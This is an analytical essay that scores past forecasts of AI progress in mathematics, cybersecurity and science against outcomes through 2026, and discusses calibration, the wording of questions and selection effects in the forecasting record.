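Dated forecasts are useful because they record whether people who knew the subject expected a result at all. A failed forecast doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster misjudged AI's capacity for new ideas. AI may be more inventive than people thought, but the problem may also have needed less invention, or companies may have spent more on computing than anyone foresaw.

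### Mathematics

AI researchers have answered questions about mathematics in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has run four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal and 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, VentureBeat reported. Todd gives the median answer from the December 2024 round, which covered more than 1,000 researchers.

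Two other sets of forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In 2022 it held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first questions to be settled. In 2025 the institute began LEAP, a monthly panel of 339 experts, which Todd joined that August. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel.

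Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet money on his forecast, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. In August 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence scored ten predictions its writer had made in January.

| Who | Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | 21.4% and 9.3% for the score AI went on to reach on MATH, a known-answer benchmark | Reached |
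| The same | 2022 | 8.6% and 2.3% for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as AI won it | July 2025 |
| AI researchers (Todd) | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 for a problem of Millennium rank | September 2026 |
| Litt (Be Giant) | March 2025 | No AI paper of top-journal quality by 2030, at 3 to 1 | Conceded August 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% for a Millennium problem by December 2027 | September 2026 |
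| LEAP experts (Murphy and colleagues) | 2025 | 60% that AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps, by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | 80% for solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Solved in July |
| Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | 20% for writing a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguable |
| Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site (Mowshowitz) | November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis settled in about 2035 | November 2026 |

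The table makes some of these people look much further off than others, mostly because they answered in different forms. A median date and a probability by a deadline can be put on one scale. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median T years away implies

chance within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

The AI researchers' median was 30 years away, which implied a chance of about 7% by the end of 2027. The formula probably overstates the chance they would have given, since many of them must have thought a solution would become more likely with time. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, also gave 7%, so his forecast gave what happened almost the same probability as the researchers' 2054 median, which people quote as an absurd miss. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. The panel's 60% by 2040 wasn't wrong, strictly speaking, because a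 solution in 2026 also counts as one by 2040.

Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the LEAP experts gave more than 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers in expert surveys change substantially with the wording of the question, so we can have little confidence in the decade of the "2054" forecast and none in the exact year.

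Some crowds did better. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asked whether AI would solve the next problem, regardless of when. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 38%. Earlier that year, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave a 58% chance that anybody would solve one by then. Multiplying the two gives a 22% chance that AI will solve one before 2028, about three times Todd's figure. This estimate is rough, because different people answered the two questions and AI's share of solutions should grow with time. But it suggests that forecasters could be fairly hopeful about the parts of a question and still give a low number for the whole.

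Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the closest forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely within a year. Todd reports that Schmidt made a forecast of this sort in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

#### The Riemann hypothesis

As late as July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s. Just before Alpöge and Claude's proof, the expected date was about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their old predictions, so the date that active forecasters expected was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. The forecast had moved by only about a decade even though OpenAI had already published hundreds of results, including the strip without zeros.

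Claude did worse than the crowd. Peter Wildeford, a leading forecaster, shared an exchange in which Claude gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of success within a 40-day window and called anything over 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median, nine years away, implies 0.8% for 40 days by the formula above, so Claude was dismissing that forecast as too high. In a post-mortem, Claude said its biggest error was not treating the question itself as a clue, since people seldom ask about a particular 40 days without a reason.

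#### What Litt thinks he got wrong

Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, $750 to $250 that AI would not, by 2030, produce number theory papers without human help that Litt judged equal to those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*. At those odds, the bet was worth taking for Litt only if the chance of AI succeeding was below 25%. Litt conceded in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its ten results, because he expected AI to meet the bet's terms very soon, though it had not yet done so.

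Before that, Litt had asked models for ideas whenever he thought about an open problem. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, he said the ideas they gave him for deep problems were "almost always sort of nonsense".

Explaining the error to Be Giant, Litt said he had imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did high-quality work in "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. In early 2025 they already had more knowledge than any human mathematician but still weren't doing good research, so he concluded that they lacked certain abilities. They then acquired some of those abilities faster than he expected, and didn't need others because superhuman strength elsewhere could make up for them. On this account, the forecast failed partly because models can produce good theorems without all the abilities a human mathematician would need.

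### Cybersecurity

The largest scored set of predictions about cybersecurity comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI helped to score the answers a year later. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected unusually fast AI progress, with half expecting machines that outdo people at every task by 2030.

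The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made forecasts that address novelty directly in two reports, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). Both use a fixed vocabulary, in which "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90% and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) extrapolated from its own tests. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) collected forecasts from 67 people about a real attack. The table also includes the survey's FrontierMath forecast because the same people made it at the same time.

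| Who | Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (Epoch AI) | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench at 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath at 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | 60% that OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | Raised |
| NCSC | January 2024 | Threat to 2025 comes from better versions of existing techniques | Apparently right |
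| NCSC | May 2025 | To 2027, "highly likely" that AI enhances existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors" | Right so far |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 | Open, but AI has finished a simulated one |
| AISI | November 2025 | Length of security tasks AI can complete doubles every 8 months | Much faster |
| RAND forecasters (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | By July 2026 | 4% for a disruptive AI-enabled attack by a state on a G20 country's infrastructure | Did not happen |

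The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, partly because of the survey's timing. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open, and the median forecast among people who had answered before then was lower than that. Respondents had no similar hint about Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons the Cybench forecast missed. Some respondents judged the test by how hard it sounded instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

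AISI extended a trend, but progress was still faster than it forecast. A doubling time of 8 months means that tasks get 2.8 times as long in a year. Even the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026 soon proved too slow.

The NCSC has the best forecasting record on novelty. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because AI can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency had forecast this in almost the same words 18 months earlier.

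The agency is also judging its own forecast, and it gives no list of attacks that outsiders could check. The forecast is about attackers, so the better candidates for new ideas don't test it. James Kettle's Shared-Parser Confusion came from a defender's laboratory, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their cryptographic findings private.

The NCSC's forecast about speed was less accurate. In May 2025 it expected that skilled people would have to stay involved in advanced attacks until 2027. Within a year, Claude Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network without help. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, so the forecast may still be correct if read strictly. People were still involved in real operations, at least in the best-known case. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored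 group had used AI for 80 to 90% of a spying campaign, according to the background to the RAND question. By December 2026 the NCSC had published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Both assessments contain caveats that could excuse a wrong forecast. The 2024 assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough" in AI. The 2025 assessment includes the sentence "Technical surprise is likely", which is honest but makes the document hard to refute.

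The RAND forecasters were right, but one question is limited evidence. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 4% gets only 1.2 times as much credit as one who gave it 20% (0.96 ÷ 0.80). The question also had little to do with new techniques. An attack using AI-written phishing messages could have counted if it disrupted services, a government or major security firm blamed a state, and reporters described it as AI-enabled. The spying campaign would not have counted, because it disrupted nothing.

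### Science

The clearest forecasts of discovery came from OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), its chief executive, Altman, wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* was more guarded. It came out that November, a month after Kevin Weil mistook old solutions to Erdős problems for new ones.

| Who | Date | Prediction | Result |
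|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2025 | Systems with "novel insights" likely in 2026 | Right in mathematics |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | Far too low in mathematics, about right in biology |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | "More significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | About two years late for mathematics, open elsewhere |
| AI Digest survey (Epoch AI) | Winter 2024–25 | 30% that OpenAI raises its risk level for biological and similar weapons from medium to high in 2025 | Raised |

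Neither statement defines an insight or a small discovery, but this hardly matters for mathematics. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is more than a very small discovery by any definition, and the code that Dana Moshkovitz found so bizarre is a fair example of a novel insight. OpenAI promised too little, even though it knew more about its unreleased models than any outsider and had commercial reasons to promise a lot.

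The same forecast seems reasonable for biology. Claude's phage repeats have no known function yet, and the protein binders it designed are new molecules made with existing tools. "Very small" may understate these results, but it describes them better than "significant" does. AI moved much faster in a field where a computer can check the answer, so a single forecast for "discoveries" was bound to be too optimistic or too pessimistic for some fields.

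Other forecasts fit that pattern. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in physical technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including bibliometric ones. Its writer cautioned that nobody else had vetted the results thoroughly.

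#### Biological risk levels

The forecast about biological weapons depended partly on novelty. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could reach the high level through either novel threats or help for novices. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked how much a model could help novices with what was already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met that second condition.

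### Whether forecasters misjudged new ideas more than test scores

Todd gives two reasons for his 7%. He didn't expect FrontierMath to saturate so fast, and he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If his second reason were typical of forecasters, they should have predicted results on open problems less accurately than benchmark scores.

We can't settle this by pooling all the forecasts, because different people made them, years apart. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold, a known-answer test. They were further off than Todd was on a Millennium problem, but they had to look three years ahead. Comparing forecasts that the same people made at the same time is fairer, and the LEAP panel made forecasts about both known-answer tests and open problems in 2025.

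| LEAP panel, 2025 | FrontierMath, main set | Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Median expectation | 75% by 2030 | Even odds in about 2037 |
| What happened | 87% by mid-2026 | September 2026 |
| Error in years | About 4 | About 11 |
| Support for the result coming by 2030 | 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% | The median expert gave 20% |

The date of 2037 comes from drawing a straight line between the panel's 20% for 2030 and its 60% for 2040. Measured in years, the error about the open problem was almost three times as large as the error about the test score, but a forecast of a later date can miss by more years if the event comes early. In the last row, the two errors are about equal, with roughly a fifth of the panel's belief favoring the actual outcome in each case. This comparison is loose because a share of experts isn't the same as a probability.

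Todd's own forecast was also too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% in September. He attributes part of the error to adding percentage points when he should have been multiplying. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

The panel badly misjudged the interval. Its medians put about seven years between a strong score on FrontierMath and an even chance of solving a Millennium problem, but the two came within a few months of each other. Claude Fable 5 scored high on FrontierMath and failed on the open Erdős problems, which showed that there was a gap, but it was short. The AI researchers of 2023 had similarly put five years between proving theorems for top journals and solving a problem of Millennium rank.

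The short interval does not prove that AI suddenly became inventive. Forecasters used "solves a Millennium problem" as a stand-in for "has deep new ideas" because the two had usually gone together for human mathematicians. Litt's account suggests that the link was weaker than it looked, since a system that knows a great deal and can work for a very long time can prove some famous theorems with less invention. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof, which built on the cascade of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, fits that explanation fairly well, but the Unique Games proof fits it badly. The failed forecasts have a likelihood ratio only modestly above 1, so separating the two explanations also requires examining the proofs themselves.

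Forecasts of routine work were also too low. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd says that AI had already passed three hours that month. The AI Digest respondents expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue can grow without new ideas, so if forecasters underestimated both revenue and task length, much of their error on open problems may come from underestimating AI's pace in general, rather than from a particular difficulty in predicting novel work.

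Of the three fields, forecasters underestimated new ideas only in mathematics, where they also expected slower progress than occurred. In security and biological risk, they were about right that AI would mostly strengthen known methods, but they expected the gains to come more slowly than they did. One reason for the difference may be that forecasters can extrapolate from past scores, while the first theorem of its kind has no earlier trend to extend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. For such a theorem, the second rule can't be applied, and the first is right until the theorem is proved.

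### Why the record may exaggerate the errors

Scoring forecasts long before their deadlines gives misleading evidence about their accuracy. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the deadlines are years later. At the end of 2027, the settled questions will be about ten milestones that arrived earlier than the forecasters thought likely. None will have failed, because the other 90 questions will still be open. The forecasters will therefore seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, even though their forecasts were accurate.

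Some of the mathematical misses are of this kind, and a single solved Millennium problem would have been weak evidence against the LEAP panel's forecasts. Counts over a whole list are harder to attribute to chance. If Damon Binder is right that 95 of 300 leading open problems were solved in 2026, people who thought such problems would last for decades were wrong about far more than the tenth that bad luck could explain. These surprises aren't independent, though, because a few models from two companies account for most of them.

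The same goes for the 2022 tournament, where only 38 of the 172 questions had been settled when the institute scored them. The four about AI's abilities all depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would miss all four. The institute also found no link between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust someone's forecasts about the distant future.

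#### Memorable misses and forgotten hits

Whether forecasters seem to have underestimated or overestimated AI depends heavily on which forecasts are selected. Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) could suggest the opposite, since only one of its five settled predictions had come true by September 2026. The ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mostly at panels and surveys, where people answer less publicly and hedge. The ledger's one correct prediction was Olympiad gold, which was also the event on which superforecasters were furthest off.

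Correct forecasts that nothing would happen are easy to forget. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. Users gave it a 1% chance, and the deadline passed without a solution. A small play-money market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, is a fairer test for 2026 because its creator fixed the list of problems in advance. The list contains the open problems that Wikipedia listed in August 2025, including the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, traders gave a 13% chance that AI would solve at least one of them before 2027.

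Some forecasts also expected progress too soon. Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure", and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, thought AI would probably do any job at a screen better, faster and more cheaply by the next year. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them. The AI Digest respondents expected models to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but they reached 80.9%. Planned Obsolescence had greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, but logistics and video advanced only as fast as it had predicted. AI was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party.

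Even a score that beats a forecast can overstate a model's progress. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But that meant solving five of only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by any AI from three to five.

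#### Rules that count the same proof differently

Suppose all these forecasts had to be settled on the evidence of two proofs.

| Question | Navier–Stokes, by OpenAI's agents | Riemann hypothesis, by Alpöge with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus: AI "operating independently", with a proof in a peer-reviewed journal | Not before a journal publishes it, and perhaps not then | No, because Alpöge guided the work |
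| Litt's bet: AI alone writes number theory of *Annals* quality | No, it isn't number theory | No, AI wasn't alone |

The second row is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The question's terms may not be met in 2026, because OpenAI's staff did some steering and journals are slow. From the headline dates alone, both this forecast and LEAP's would seem wrong by a decade.

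A forecast in Planned Obsolescence had the same problem with wording. The writer had given AI a 20% chance to "write a paper" fit for a top journal, and decided in the summer of 2026 that it had happened. Several readers objected that AI could find such proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper alone. The writer agreed that this made the prediction ambiguous, but considered it "beaten in spirit". Moshkovitz's complaint two months later that the Unique Games paper was unreadable shows that the objection was substantive.

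None of these questions is about whether the proof contains a new idea. A forecast about novelty would need a different rule for settling it, such as three specialists from outside the company searching for a precedent and finding none. That would take more time and money than checking a date or a score, which is presumably why forecasting sites have so many questions of those two kinds.

Forecasters have started to raise their odds, perhaps too much. In the days after the Riemann proof, a real-money market on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low and that the market's odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are still too low.
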